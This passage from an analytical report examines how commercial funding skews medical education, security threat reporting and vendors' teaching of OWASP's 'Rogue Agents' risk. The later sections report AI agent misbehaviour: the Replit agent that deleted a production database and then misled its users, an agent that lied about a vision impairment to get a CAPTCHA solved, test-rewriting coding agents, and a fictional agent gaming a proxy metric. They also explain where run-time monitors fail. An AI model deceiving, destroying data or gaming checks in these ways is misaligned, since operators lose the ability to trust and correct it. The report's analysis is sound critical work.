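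The study did not compare the sponsored courses with unsponsored ones, and the researchers knew who had paid when they looked for marketing messages. Fugh-Berman directs PharmedOut, a Georgetown University project critical of drug marketing, and is a paid expert witness for people suing drug companies. The other two researchers worked on the study as PharmedOut interns.

In their subtitle, they accuse the industry of "inventing a disease", which goes too far. They write that industry established the disorder in 2004, but they take its definition from a 2000 edition of the American psychiatric manual, the DSM. Tiefer (2006), in *Female Sexual Dysfunction*, gives a more convincing account of the companies' influence. Pfizer spent years seeking approval for Viagra as a treatment for women with an arousal disorder and gave up in 2004, after trials with about 3,000 women proved inconclusive. That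 year promotion shifted to low desire, for which Procter & Gamble was developing a testosterone patch. Tiefer led a campaign against this kind of medicine and is hardly neutral either, but the timing of the shift suggests that the condition being promoted depended on the drug being developed.

Some of the ten messages also appear in guidance from doctors' own organisations. The Committee on Practice Bulletins—Gynecology (2011), writing for US obstetricians and gynaecologists, listed obstacles to discussing sex with patients, including doctors' lack of training and confidence, the perception that few treatments exist, and a tendency to underestimate how common sexual problems are. Either the sponsored courses were accurate on these points, or the committee and the courses drew on the same industry-funded research. The same two explanations are possible for the overlap between OWASP's lists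 and courses that vendors do not fund.

### Courses on binge eating

Jung and Fugh-Berman (2020), in *Marketing Messages in Continuing Medical Education (CME) Modules on Binge-Eating Disorder (BED)*, looked for every online course on binge-eating disorder available in 2015. They planned to compare courses with and without industry funding, which the earlier study had not done. They found 27 accredited courses, all funded by Shire. Shire makes Vyvanse (lisdexamfetamine), an amphetamine-type drug for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder that in January 2015 became the first drug approved for binge-eating disorder. Fourteen of the courses came out before that approval.

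A doctor who searched online for course credits on binge eating in 2015 would probably have found only courses Shire had paid for, which would leave no comparison group of doctors who took unsponsored courses. Shire had cut its funding for courses on attention deficit disorder as its exclusive rights to sell its drug for that disorder neared their end, and had raised its funding for courses on binge eating. It spent about $4 million on making doctors more aware of binge eating in the 18 months before the drug was approved for that condition.

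The two sets of courses had different sponsors and dealt with unrelated conditions, but they shared much of their content:

| Subject | Low sexual desire | Binge eating |
|---|---|---|
| How common | very common and underdiagnosed | highly prevalent but often missed |
| Who may have it | women who are unaware that they are unwell | anyone, whatever their age, sex or weight |
| What doctors should do | start the conversation | question patients closely |
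| Harm | can profoundly affect quality of life | poor quality of life |
| Treatment | no drugs for women, though men have them | other treatments inferior, as they do not cause weight loss |

The courses on binge eating also taught doctors about the sponsor's drug, even before it was approved for that use. Speakers called it highly effective and described psychotherapy as effective but hard to find. They often mentioned that the drug causes weight loss, although its label warns against using it to lose weight. Jung and Fugh-Berman found that no course mentioned the drug's high potential for abuse or its serious harms, such as stroke and sudden death. These omissions are the strongest evidence of bias in either study, because a reader can check them against the label without deciding whether the disorder is real.

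Seven of the 16 presenters had received consulting fees from Shire. All seven appeared in at least two courses, and none of the five presenters who appeared in only one reported a tie. Four presenters came from one treatment centre, which received about $370,000 in research payments from Shire between 2013 and 2015. Twenty-nine slides were used in more than one course, including one that was used in 11. Jung and Fugh-Berman suspect that the company supplied a common set. That is plausible for slides used by speakers at different institutions, but 13 of the 29 were shared only among staff of the one centre, who may have borrowed them from each other.

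Jung and Fugh-Berman write that all 12 of their themes were present in every course, but their table of examples lists between 7 and 13 courses for each of the first five themes. The table may cover only the courses they quoted.

Medscape, the education company that produced three of the 27 courses, objected. In Geissel's letter *Re: Marketing Messages in Continuing Medical Education* (2020), the company said that it had developed all three without commercial influence, that none contained the repeated slides, and that the courses rarely mentioned the drug and correctly called it a stimulant. Independent reviewers had checked two of the three and found no bias. These objections are a good reason not to assume that all 27 courses were alike.

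Fugh-Berman and Jung (2020) answered in their *Response* with examples from Medscape's own material, including two test questions that don't mention a drug. In the first, a woman weighing 265 pounds comes in with a sore back. The answer marked correct was to ask her in private whether she had trouble with binge eating, and advising a strict diet and exercise was marked wrong. In the second, the answer marked correct was that most people with obesity show binge-eating behaviour. A different Shire-funded course put binge-eating disorder at 2.6% of US adults, and more than a third of US adults were obese, so most obese people cannot have had the disorder. Binge-eating behaviour is a broader category, but a doctor who believed the second answer would look for binge eating in a very large number of patients.

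How much attention binge eating deserved is a separate question. The DSM listed the disorder for further study in 1994 and recognised it in 2013, lowering the threshold from bingeing twice a week for six months to once a week for three. Frances (2015), in *Binge eating disorder*, had tried to get it dropped from the manual, expecting a fad diagnosis that drug companies would exploit. Jung and Fugh-Berman doubt that it is a distinct disease but accept that binge eating is abnormal and that therapy helps. Some patients may well have benefited when their doctors took a Shire-funded course and began asking about binge eating.

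### An opioid maker's own documents

Both studies inferred what the sponsor wanted from the content of courses. Lawsuits over the US opioid crisis put more than a million records from the painkiller maker Mallinckrodt into a public archive, which allows a more direct look at one sponsor. Bernisson and Sismondo (2024), in *Promoting opioids, a story about how to influence medical science and opinions*, searched the archive and extracted 876 contracts for trials, articles, speakers, courses and similar work.

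The documents show that Mallinckrodt had an "unbranded" strategy for its painkiller Xartemis, which meant promoting a problem without naming the product. The objective was to "further instill the unmet need in acute pain management" and change how doctors thought about the fast-acting pills they already used. The claim that doctors undertreated pain recurred in articles the company sponsored.

The largest course grant that Bernisson and Sismondo describe paid an education company $2.5 million to teach doctors about managing opioid risks, in response to an FDA plan. Mallinckrodt's manager for medical education listed informal goals for the money. One was to "improve patient outcomes through education on higher doses", which could mean encouraging higher doses or teaching doctors to handle them safely. The others were to be seen by the FDA as caring about safe prescribing and to raise the company's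 standing with influential doctors and patient groups. Mallinckrodt could have achieved those two goals with an entirely accurate course.

Mallinckrodt also bought openly promotional talks. Under one contract, it paid $677,110 for 175 events about its drug Exalgo in three months, or almost $3,900 each. The FDA counts such talks as promotion, and speakers normally cannot change the content. Education companies, by contrast, called their course proposals "grant requests", even when the courses were clearly linked to a company's products.

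The archive has large gaps. Most of the records date from 2011 to 2014, and most contracts from the education companies are missing. Mallinckrodt is also unusual because it was sued for its part in a public disaster. Its files show what people at one company hoped to get from courses, but not whether doctors changed their minds.

### The accreditor's defence

Graham McMahon heads the Accreditation Council for Continuing Medical Education (ACCME), which sets the rules for accredited courses in the US. In *Accreditation rules safeguard continuing medical education from commercial influence* (2015), McMahon accused Meixel and colleagues of making misleading and unsupported claims. Policy & Medicine's *ACCME* (2015), a sympathetic account of the reply, summarizes its main arguments. McMahon considered all ten messages appropriate teaching about "an established disorder" and saw part of the purpose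 of accredited education as making doctors aware of newly identified diseases. ACCME audits providers at random, and McMahon said that only 11% of providers received commercial support.

According to the same account, the critics had not identified any accredited courses that contained marketing messages. This is wrong, since Meixel and colleagues listed all 14 courses, and every one was accredited. The real disagreement is over whether the messages were marketing, and McMahon has a point there. Nobody would object if a course on high blood pressure taught that the condition is common, harmful and often missed, and that doctors should check for it. But this defence works only if the disorder is established, which the critics deny. By 2015 the DSM had merged the disorder with problems of arousal and no longer listed it separately.

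Fugh-Berman and Hogenmiller (2015), in *CME stands for commercial medical education*, replied that the 11% left out in-kind support, such as a hotel room or meal that a company pays for directly. ACCME told the trade magazine MM&M that it does collect data on the type of in-kind support, but not on hotel rooms or other event costs. ACCME had stopped asking for dollar values in 2011 because providers could not always estimate them. The 11% is also a share of providers (or of courses, in Fugh-Berman and Hogenmiller's version), not of money. Companies supplied $1 billion in 2008, about half of all CME funding, according to American Medical News (2010). Industry funding fell steeply after that, so the two figures do not contradict each other, but the 11% is weak evidence of how much teaching sponsors pay for.

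In a more important part of the reply, which a medical blog reposted as *Positioning invented diseases prior to product launch, convincing physicians of ‘unmet needs’* (2015), Fugh-Berman and Hogenmiller argue that CME is useful for marketing because it never promotes products directly. If so, checking a course for product promotion would miss much of what the sponsor paid for. One weakness of the argument is that it is hard to refute, since its supporters could take the absence of product claims as a sign of clever marketing. The dispute resumed in 2021, when Fugh-Berman published *Industry-funded medical education is always promotion* and McMahon answered with *Accreditation rules ensure that CME serves the needs of patients and the public*.

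The two sides disagree largely because they are looking at different things. ACCME accredits the organisations that offer courses, and its standards are meant to keep each course free of commercial bias. Even if every organisation met those standards, doctors could still be left with 27 courses on binge eating and very little on conditions that no company wants to treat. Neither side measured the overall mix of subjects.

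### Learners rarely report bias

Doctors who take sponsored courses almost always rate them as unbiased. The largest study, *Low Rates of Reporting Commercial Bias by Physicians*, used more than a million evaluation forms from online courses. Doctors reported bias on 0.84% of forms for courses with commercial support and 0.48% for those without. The rate was 75% higher for sponsored courses, but this was a difference of fewer than four complaints per thousand forms.

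Studies of individual institutions had similar results. The Cleveland Clinic's study covered 346 activities and 95,429 participants, according to Policy & Medicine's *Cleveland Clinic Study of CME Bias Found No Evidence of Difference*. MM&M reports that between 97% and 99% of learners rated sponsored courses free of commercial bias. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, studied 213 live courses and found that participants perceived little bias at any level of industry support. Their lead author, Michael Steinman, told American Medical News that the courses might still have contained bias too subtle for participants to notice.

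The courses may have been fair. Accreditation rules forbid the crudest kinds of promotion, and the two institutions screened courses more strictly than the rules required. But learners can rate only the course they took. A doctor who took one course on binge eating would not know that one of its slides had appeared in ten others, and would notice a missing warning about abuse only if they already knew the drug's label. Some doctors do not even know who paid for a course. *State of play of CME in Europe in 2015* describes a panel of doctors who worried about industry bias but could not tell when industry money was involved. They trusted events held with national medical societies, though companies may also have funded those events.

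Doctors are more suspicious of sponsorship in general than of the courses they have just taken. *Industry-supported CME offers potential for bias, study says* (Krupa, 2011) reports a survey of 770 doctors and other health professionals. Nearly 90% said that commercial support creates a potential for bias, but only 15% wanted to abolish such support.

### What doctors came to believe

The three content studies show what companies wanted or what courses taught, but none measured whether doctors then looked for the disease more often. Two before-and-after studies come closer to measuring this, but the researchers in both were from companies that sell medical education.

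Pri-Med, one of these companies, studied Boehringer-funded live courses on low sexual desire. After the courses, more primary care clinicians said they would screen for the disorder, according to Meixel and colleagues, who do not give the size of the increase. This is the most direct evidence that sponsored teaching changes which diseases doctors intend to look for. But the study measured stated intentions, and clinicians who sincerely plan to screen right after a course may never find the time.

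Medscape tested doctors before and after a Shire-funded course on eating disorders. Fugh-Berman and Jung report that the share who would keep a particular patient on lisdexamfetamine for binge eating rose from 40% to 82%. This is a much bigger change than any in the better prescribing studies, but the doctors were answering the same question again at the end of a course designed to teach them the answer. Any good course would produce a similar jump. The result also doesn't show whether the doctors would diagnose more patients, since the patient in the question was already taking the drug. One of the course's teachers helped write the report on its effects.

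A stronger study would randomly assign doctors to a sponsored or an independent course, then count how many patients they questioned about the disease and how many they diagnosed with it over the following year. It would also need to check whether the new diagnoses were correct, because more diagnoses could mean that doctors were finding sick patients who had been missed or that they were diagnosing healthy people.

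Even if doctors accept that a disease matters, they may not prescribe the sponsor's drug for it. The FDA approved flibanserin in 2015, five years after Meixel and colleagues collected their 14 courses. Doctors wrote only 227 prescriptions in the drug's first few weeks on the market, according to Bloomberg figures cited by MM&M. In 2010 the FDA's advisers had found little evidence that the drug increased desire, and doctors who believed in the disorder could have reached the same view.

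## Have commercial interests skewed security firms' reporting before?

Vendors' threat reports are easier to study than their courses, because anyone can collect the reports and compare them with other researchers' findings. Trainers also take examples from these reports, so skewed reporting could affect even practitioners whose courses no vendor funded.

### Attacks on civil society

Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay (2020), in *A tale of two cybers*, studied how often security firms wrote about threats to civil society, which includes activists, journalists and charities. They collected 700 public reports from 2009 to 2018 on digital attacks aimed at particular victims, 629 by security firms and 71 by independent research centres. The reports came from publishers' websites and community-run archives. The researchers coded each one for details including the kind of victim, the country and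 the government that seemed responsible.

Of the firms' 629 reports, 82 (13%) mentioned such a threat. Only 22 (4% of the total) made it their main subject, while 30 gave it limited analysis and 30 mentioned it in passing. Firms wrote even less about commercial spyware, which governments buy to break into phones. Eight reports tracked its use against particular targets, and two of those mentioned civil society. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found signs of such spyware in 12 countries in 2012 and in 51 by 2018.

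Firms and independent centres also found different victims and culprits. In Africa, firms reported three operations against civil society, all in Egypt. The independent centres wrote roughly a ninth as many reports but documented twelve operations there, in five countries. When firms linked an attack on civil society to a government, that government was China, Russia or Iran in 35 of 40 cases. Those three countries made up 6 of 17 cases in the independent reports, which also covered governments such as Ethiopia, Mexico and Saudi Arabia.

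The 13% figure alone does not prove under-reporting, because nobody knows what share of attacks hit civil society. The researchers decided in advance that any small proportion would confirm their hypothesis, which is a lenient test. The independent reports cannot supply the true share because, as the researchers acknowledge, those centres deliberately look for attacks on civil society. Deibert also directs Citizen Lab, whose investigations supplied all three case studies. The differences in geography and culprits are better evidence, because they show that firms left out attacks that others found.

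### How accurate reports can add up to a false picture

Maschmeyer and his co-authors argue that threats pass through two filters before the public reads about them. A firm mostly sees the threats that face its paying customers, and of those it publishes the ones likely to win it more customers. Free reports advertise the firm's paid intelligence and protection services. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, then a researcher at the vendor Kaspersky, described their purpose as a "PR-coup". From public statements, earlier research and one interview with an analyst, Maschmeyer's team identified three things that get an attack into a report: a new technique, a prominent victim and a prominent attacker. Attacks that lack all three, such as a basic phishing email sent to a small charity, are therefore less likely to be reported.

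The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose attackers hit 60 charities and 40 companies in a year.

- Few charities buy security products, so vendors see only 6 of the attacks on charities but 32 of those on companies.
- Vendors then publish the cases that make good advertising: 1 of the 6 and 16 of the 32.
- The public gets 17 reports, and one of them (about 6%) concerns a charity, although charities suffered 60% of the attacks.

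Checking the reports one at a time would not reveal the problem, because each could be accurate. In this example the first filter causes most of the skew, since charities already make up only 16% of the attacks vendors see.

Some evidence suggests that vendors see very different threats. *A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* (2026) cites earlier research by Bouwman and colleagues, who had full access to the paid intelligence feeds of two leading vendors. The feeds overlapped by only 2.5% to 4.0% on the attackers they tracked. Differences in the vendors' customers or data collection methods could explain this.

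### Did firms miss the attacks or leave them out?

The three case studies help separate the two filters. Each starts with an attack that Citizen Lab investigated, then covers what firms published about the same attacker.

In the first, called Tainted Leaks, the attackers stole emails from David Satter, a journalist critical of the Kremlin, and leaked them with false material mixed in. The evidence pointed to APT28, a hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence. Firms had written 57 reports on APT28, but only 15 mentioned civil society and only two made it a priority. (The paper gives 39 as the number that left it out, but 57 minus 15 is 42.) Yet the study gives a full count of targets for two campaigns, and civil society came second in both. In the campaign that included the attack on Satter, it made up 21% of targets, just behind governments at 24%. In the other, which the vendor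 SecureWorks analysed, it made up 36%, behind the military at 41%. A practitioner who relied on the firms' reports would have thought of APT28 mainly as a danger to governments and large companies.

The second attacker spent about $1,000 on a phishing campaign against Tibetan activists. Citizen Lab reported the campaign, but no security firm did, before or after. Six months later, the vendor Recorded Future published a report on what it believed was the same attacker, whose methods had become more sophisticated by then. This fits the idea that firms prefer novel techniques, but it is equally possible that no firm had a customer who would have noticed the earlier emails.

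The third case also involved Tibetan activists. The attacker, known as Tropic Trooper, had targeted governments and companies too. Five firms published reports on it, and none mentioned civil society. PwC's report quoted Citizen Lab's earlier research on the attacker, so its writers had probably read about the activists. Trend Micro's report listed a web address containing the word "tibetnews" among the technical traces of the attacks but did not discuss it. The researchers concede that this is not conclusive, since an analyst could copy a long list of addresses into a report without thinking about any one of them.

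Another possible explanation, besides commercial bias, is that firms lack data on people they don't serve. That could fully explain the second case. It works less well for APT28, since vendors' own research had identified journalists and activists as targets. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Eliminating a Blind Spot*, a post drawing on the same research, notes that the industry collects enormous amounts of data but lets business interests set its priorities. Both explanations probably apply, and the study cannot show how much each contributes. Critics can press firms to publish data they already have, but somebody else has to pay for investigations where firms have none.

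Vendors may have improved since 2018, when the dataset ends. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2024) warns that threats to civil society groups are hard to measure accurately, but it cites Microsoft's finding that non-governmental organisations and think tanks were the second most common target of state-sponsored attackers in 2023. Thales, also a vendor, repeats the researchers' warning in *Civil society*, which reminds readers that commercial reports tend to focus on sectors that can afford to pay for intelligence.

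The same two filters could affect reporting on AI. A vendor whose tool inspects prompts will collect many injection attempts. But if an AI agent misreports its own work, the tool will probably record the report as an ordinary answer. The vendor could then have plenty of data on attacks and almost none on alignment failures, without having decided to ignore those failures.

### Survey totals that rest on a few answers

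Security firms also publish estimates of what cybercrime costs, and these can be badly wrong for purely statistical reasons. *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) examines estimates from companies and government agencies. Most of these estimates come from asking a sample of people what they lost and scaling the answers up to the whole population.

Suppose a survey reaches 1,000 people in a country of 200 million, so each dollar of reported loss adds $200,000 to the estimated national total. Twenty people say they were victims. Nineteen lost $200 each, and the twentieth claims to have lost $50,000.

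- The nineteen ordinary victims add 19 × $200 × 200,000 = $760 million.
- The twentieth adds $50,000 × 200,000 = $10 billion.
- The published total is $10.76 billion, and 93% of it comes from one person whose answer nobody checked.

If that person invented the loss, the true figure is about a fourteenth of the published one. Mistakes in the other direction cannot cancel this out, because nobody can report a loss below zero. A victim who forgets a $200 loss lowers the total by only $40 million.

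A few large answers can dominate a survey's estimate of losses. In 2006 the US Federal Trade Commission surveyed almost 5,000 people about identity theft and discarded two answers that did not hold up. Keeping them would have added $37.3 billion to its $15.6 billion estimate of the national cost, more than tripling it. In a Gartner survey of phishing victims, the average loss was $857 but the median was $200, a sign that a few large claims dominated the total.

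Victims may also be more willing to answer surveys. If they are five times as likely to respond as everyone else, a survey of a rare crime will overestimate the share of victims about fivefold. Gartner's survey put the share of people who had fallen for phishing about ten times higher than estimates made without surveys.

Florêncio and Herley, who worked for Microsoft, conclude that these surveys cannot be trusted at all. They recommend discarding any estimate given without a median or another measure of how concentrated the losses are. The flaw also affected a government agency, so it does not depend on a commercial motive. But the errors tend to make the problem look bigger, so a company that sells protection has little reason to look for them. A survey of what AI incidents have cost companies would have the same weakness if only a few respondents had suffered a serious incident.

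### The claim that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks

In April 2025, two researchers at MIT's business school and two employees of the vendor Safe Security published *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, a working paper on ransomware, malicious software that typically locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The paper states that "AI drives 80% of the ransomware attacks" (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025).

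The method does not support the paper's claim. The paper labels whole criminal groups as users of AI and counts all their attacks as AI-related, with no evidence that AI played a part in the individual attacks. Eight such groups carried out 2,272 of the 2,811 recorded attacks, or 80.83%.

There is little evidence for the labels. Of the eight sources cited beside the groups' names, only two have AI in their titles. One is about a prediction that Akira was "poised to unleash" AI-driven attacks in 2025, after the period the figure covers. The other is a report by Check Point on Funksec, which carried out 74 of the attacks, or less than 3%.

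The denominator is wrong too. The 2,811 attacks are exactly the sum of the 2024 attacks by ten groups in another of the paper's tables, which lists all ten as "AI-associated". They are not all the ransomware attacks of the period, or a sample of them. The 80.83% is the share of those 2,811 attacks carried out by eight of the ten groups, leaving out Play and Medusa. It would not measure how much ransomware involves AI even if every label were correct.

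Safe Security stood to gain from the claim because it sells software that quantifies a company's cyber risk. It also advertises algorithms ["co-developed with MIT"]. The paper recommends automated risk quantification as a defence and supports this by citing a page on Safe Security's website. The lead author, Michael Siegel, appears on the company's undated *Technical Advisory Board* page, but the paper's title page gives only his MIT posts. None of this shows that the company's interests caused the errors. Researchers also like striking numbers, and university press offices have their own reasons to promote them.

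The claim spread for months before anyone withdrew it. TechRadar repeated it in *Only 20% of ransomware is not powered by AI*, and Sivesind wrote on a security trade site, in *When Ransomware Meets AI* (September 2025), that the figure came from "comprehensive, real-world data". Both articles described the attacks as powered by AI, which is a stronger claim than saying that the groups behind them had used AI, though the paper's own title had already made the stronger claim.

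Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who monitors many of the groups, called the findings "almost complete nonsense", according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025). Beaumont also pointed out that the paper describes Emotet, malware that had been gone for years, as driven by AI. MIT Sloan took the paper down in late 2025. Siegel promised an updated version and said its main points were that criminals' use of AI was growing, that someone should find a way to measure it, and that companies could prepare.

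In a note on its own article about the research, Church's *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*, MIT Sloan now says that it has removed references to the paper. The article no longer includes the number, but it still recommends the same three kinds of defence that the number had helped to promote, including automated risk analysis.

### Independent evidence on criminals' use of AI

Not all vendors exaggerate. SC Magazine UK quotes Rik Ferguson of the vendor Forescout, who calls the loud headlines about AI-powered ransomware "mostly hyperbole". The magazine also cites Robert McArdle of Trend Micro, who says recent samples of such ransomware came from academic research, not real attacks. *Beyond the Hype*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, attributes most innovation in ransomware to the way criminals organise their business, and predicts that AI will improve that business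 without revolutionising it.

The largest independent test so far, *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), studied a database of more than 100 million posts from underground forums, partly by hand and partly with a language model. It found some early use of AI in simple fraud and in large-scale, low-profit schemes, but little sign that AI had disrupted cybercrime or made criminals much more skilled. Many forum members did not find the tools especially useful, according to Euronews' *Cybercriminals gave AI a go and came away disappointed, study finds* (2026).

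Forum posts have their own selection bias, because skilled groups and government hackers have little reason to discuss their methods where researchers can read them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that AI developers increasingly report attackers, including some linked to governments, using their models. It also warns that such reports are rarely enough to conclude with confidence that AI caused a trend. The forum study came out in March 2026, so it cannot cover the much more capable models released since. It is weak evidence about what criminals can do with AI now, though it is good evidence that the 80% claim was far too high for 2024.

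The forum study is consistent with some of what AI security vendors teach. The University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals* says that, contrary to the industry's reports, the most pressing risks probably come from legitimate companies that adopt poorly secured AI agents or release insecure code written with AI. Vendors already sell protection for agents, so they and the independent researchers agree on that risk. Insecure code is harder to classify, because the flaw can come from the model while the harm comes from an attacker who finds it later.

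## How do vendors teach alignment failures?

Vendors' teaching could neglect alignment failures by leaving them out or by describing them in a way that suits the products on sale. Many vendors have written guides to the risks in OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications, so we can compare how they treat the same ten risks. OWASP (2025) published the list in December 2025 with help from more than 100 experts. The tenth entry, Rogue Agents, is the obvious place to discuss an agent that does harm without being attacked.

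### OWASP's entry on rogue agents

Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, who led the work on the list, had such agents in mind. In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, the post that launched it, they wrote that some agents had begun to show "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action". Their example was the Replit agent that deleted a production database and then gave misleading answers about it.

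OWASP's one-sentence definition is narrower. As Sotiropoulos presented it in January 2026, rogue agents are "compromised or malicious" agents that abandon their goals, collude, copy themselves or hijack workflows, "acting as autonomous insider threats". In security, an insider threat is usually an employee who abuses legitimate access, for instance to steal data. Sotiropoulos also mentions agents that become misaligned, but his list of causes (repeated injections, drifting behaviour and compromised components) does not include training. In the slide on poisoned memory, an attacker causes "persistent misalignment" by planting false information.

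PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI10*, a vendor's summary named after the entry's code, says the entry concerns what an agent does once it has started to diverge, whatever the cause. Covering several causes in one definition is practical because someone who has to stop an agent from deleting files does not need to know why it is deleting them. The cause matters afterwards, because removing a poisoned document may solve the problem if the document misled the agent, but an agent that learned the behaviour in training will bring it to the next task.

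The "Rogue Agents" heading also covers agents that do exactly what their operators want. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of agent failures, files an incident under Rogue Agents if an agent behaves harmfully or deceptively outside its intended function or authorised scope, including when an adversary runs the agent. The category therefore includes agents that follow a criminal's instructions as well as Replit's agent, which disobeyed its instructions, so a count of "rogue agent" incidents would be a poor measure of alignment failures.

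OWASP's advice on rogue agents is mostly about containment. Velida's *Preventing Rogue AI Agents* applies it to Biotrackr, a hobby chatbot that answers questions about Velida's own health data. Velida counts seven guidelines, including signed logs that nobody can alter, sandboxes with few permissions, "watchdog" agents that look for odd behaviour in other agents, and a kill switch. All of these work from outside the model.

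OWASP had already separated misaligned behaviour from rogue agents in a longer document, *Agentic AI* (2025), whose latest version came out in the same month as the Top 10. One of its 17 threats is "misaligned and deceptive behaviors", which arise when agents develop harmful strategies "without direct malicious input". In one example, an agent got a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep machines out, by claiming to have a vision impairment. The separate threat of rogue agents is limited to malicious or compromised agents. The first remedy for misaligned behaviour is to train models to recognise and refuse harmful tasks, which usually only a model's developer can do. OWASP also suggests testing for deception and points to research by the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI.

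The longer document is inconsistent, since a later passage on the same threat begins with attackers exploiting prompt injection. But a practitioner who read it would at least learn that misalignment can start without an attacker and that training is part of the remedy. Most vendors teach the Top 10, which has no separate entry for the threat. Any list of ten has to merge some risks, and this one put misalignment under a heading that OWASP had used for hijacked agents.

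### Ten entries in one vendor's guide

Palo Alto Networks, a large security vendor and one of the OWASP project's sponsors, has turned the list into a guide for security chiefs. Its *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* gives each risk a page with a description, advice and a box headed "How Palo Alto Networks Helps".

The table codes the ten entries by three questions. An entry assumes an outside attacker if its description offers no other way for the harm to start. "Either" means the description allows for harm with or without an attacker. Advice acts only at run time if every item involves watching, checking or stopping an agent that is already working, rather than setting its task, components or limits in advance.

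| Entry | How the harm starts | Attacker assumed? | Run time only? | Product offered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Goal hijack | instructions conflict, or someone manipulates them | either | no | yes |
| 2. Tool misuse | an attacker talks the agent into misusing a tool | yes | no | yes |
| 3. Identity and privilege abuse | permissions are too broad or last too long | no | no | yes |
| 4. Supply chain | an attacker tampers with something the agent loads | yes | no | yes |
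| 5. Unexpected code execution | nobody checks an output before it takes effect | no | yes | yes |
| 6. Memory poisoning | attackers influence what the agent remembers | yes | no | yes |
| 7. Insecure communication | agents reinforce each other's bad instructions | no | no | yes |
| 8. Cascading failures | one mistake grows through a chain of actions | no | no | yes |
| 9. Exploiting human trust | a compromised or misaligned agent misleads someone | either | yes | yes |
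| 10. Rogue agents | an attacker compromises the agent, or errors build up | either | yes | yes |
| **Total** | | **3 yes, 3 either, 4 no** | **3 yes, 7 no** | **10 yes** |

One reader made these judgements knowing who published the guide, so a proper test of the second link in the chain would still need a blind comparison. The coding rule affects the run-time column most. If limits that software enforces while the agent works also count as run-time advice, entries 2, 6, 7 and 8 change and the total rises from three to seven.

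The first column shows that only three descriptions require an attacker, which counts against the idea that vendors blame everything on attackers. Palo Alto Networks' own descriptions are broader than OWASP's short definitions, which the guide reprints in a figure. For example, OWASP defines the exploitation of human trust as something attackers do, while the vendor's page on it allows for an agent that is misaligned without any attacker involved.

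All ten product boxes mention something hostile, such as injected instructions or malicious code, even where the entry's description does not. Entry 8 describes a single mistake that escalates, but its box offers to block outputs that contain malicious instructions or jailbreak attempts (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training), along with other unsafe behaviour. Entry 9 describes a misaligned agent that talks people into approving harmful actions, but its box explains how the product stops attackers from exploiting people's trust in the agent.

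The page on rogue agents begins frankly: "Sometimes the threat isn't an external attacker, but the agent itself." It goes on to compare such an agent to "an autonomous insider threat", following OWASP's wording, and gives four pieces of advice:

1. Define what is normal for each agent and flag high-risk actions that don't fit.
2. Stop agents from sending sensitive data to unauthorised parties.
3. Block contact with command-and-control servers, which hackers use to send orders to machines they have taken over.
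4. Isolate an agent that shows signs of acting against the company's interests.

The third piece of advice makes sense only if a hacker is giving the agent orders, which isn't the case when an agent misbehaves because of its training. The second could stop a misaligned agent from leaking data, but not from giving its own user a false report.

The guide describes a rogue agent as one "misaligned through cumulative errors", meaning it starts out well and gets worse. Watching for departures from normal behaviour suits that kind of failure. But a coding agent that learned in training to rewrite tests will do so from the first day it is deployed. If the practitioner uses the first month's behaviour as the baseline, rewriting tests will look normal.

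Misalignment comes up in only two of the ten descriptions, entries 9 and 10, and the advice for both applies only at run time. Ten entries are too few to conclude much from that. More tellingly, none of the ten lists of advice includes choosing a different model, asking the developer how the model behaved in tests, or delaying a deployment. The closest item, under supply chains, is checking for "compromised models", which again implies an attacker. The guide ends with the assurance, "You don't need to slow innovation to secure agents."

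Palo Alto Networks gives alignment failures even less space elsewhere. Its *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here* (2025), published the day after the list, discusses four of the ten risks as examples but leaves out rogue agents. Despite its title, the company's *Preventing AI Agents from Going Rogue* explains that agents act on every instruction they receive, which malicious actors exploit through prompt injection and by hijacking tools.

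### Other vendors' versions

Snyk, another sponsor of the OWASP project, teaches the subject in more depth in *Rogue agents*, a free lesson of about 20 minutes. The lesson follows a fictional agent called Indexer that maintains a company's internal search engine. After reading a document suggesting that rarely opened material has little value, Indexer starts ranking security advisories and incident reports so low that nobody can find them. Investigators later find no malicious code or policy breach, because Indexer had permission for everything it did.

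Much of this would help a practitioner recognise an alignment failure. Snyk explains how an agent can pursue something measurable, such as how often people open a document, instead of the goal its operators intended, and how it can obey every rule and still defeat the purpose of its task. Snyk's real-world example is Knight Capital, a trading firm whose software lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after a faulty update, with no attacker involved.

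In Snyk's lesson, Indexer performs flawlessly for months and goes wrong only after it reads what Snyk calls a "poisoned document". Some of Snyk's remedies would also work for behaviour learned in training. One is to keep checking that staff can still find important categories of document, which would reveal a bad ranking whenever it began. Others include tracking which agents depend on each other, and reviewing the model version, prompts and tools before putting a suspect agent back to work. The operator carries out all of these. An advertisement in the middle of the lesson offers a free scan to verify that the reader's code "doesn't include this or other vulnerabilities". A code scan seems unlikely to find this problem, because Snyk's story involves no malicious code.

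Microsoft sells both security products and tools for building agents. Its *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* defines rogue agents as ones "drifting or being compromised". It notes that an agent can be "working as designed" and still do things a person would not approve, and attributes this to configuration problems: unclear boundaries, broad permissions and loosely governed tools. Microsoft's main safeguard against rogue agents is that those built in Copilot Studio cannot change their own logic unless someone republishes them. This would stop an agent from quietly giving itself a new tool, but would not affect anything the underlying model had learned before the customer switched the agent on.

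Auth0's *Why Your AI Agents Need an Identity Layer* (2026) defines rogue agents as compromised agents, and groups them with poisoned memory as failures caused by bad data. Auth0 sells login and permission systems, and is unusually open about their limits. It writes that identity controls cannot prevent tampered components, code-execution flaws or cascading failures at the source, and can only limit the damage. The same is true of rogue agents, but Auth0 leaves them off that list and offers to cut off their credentials.

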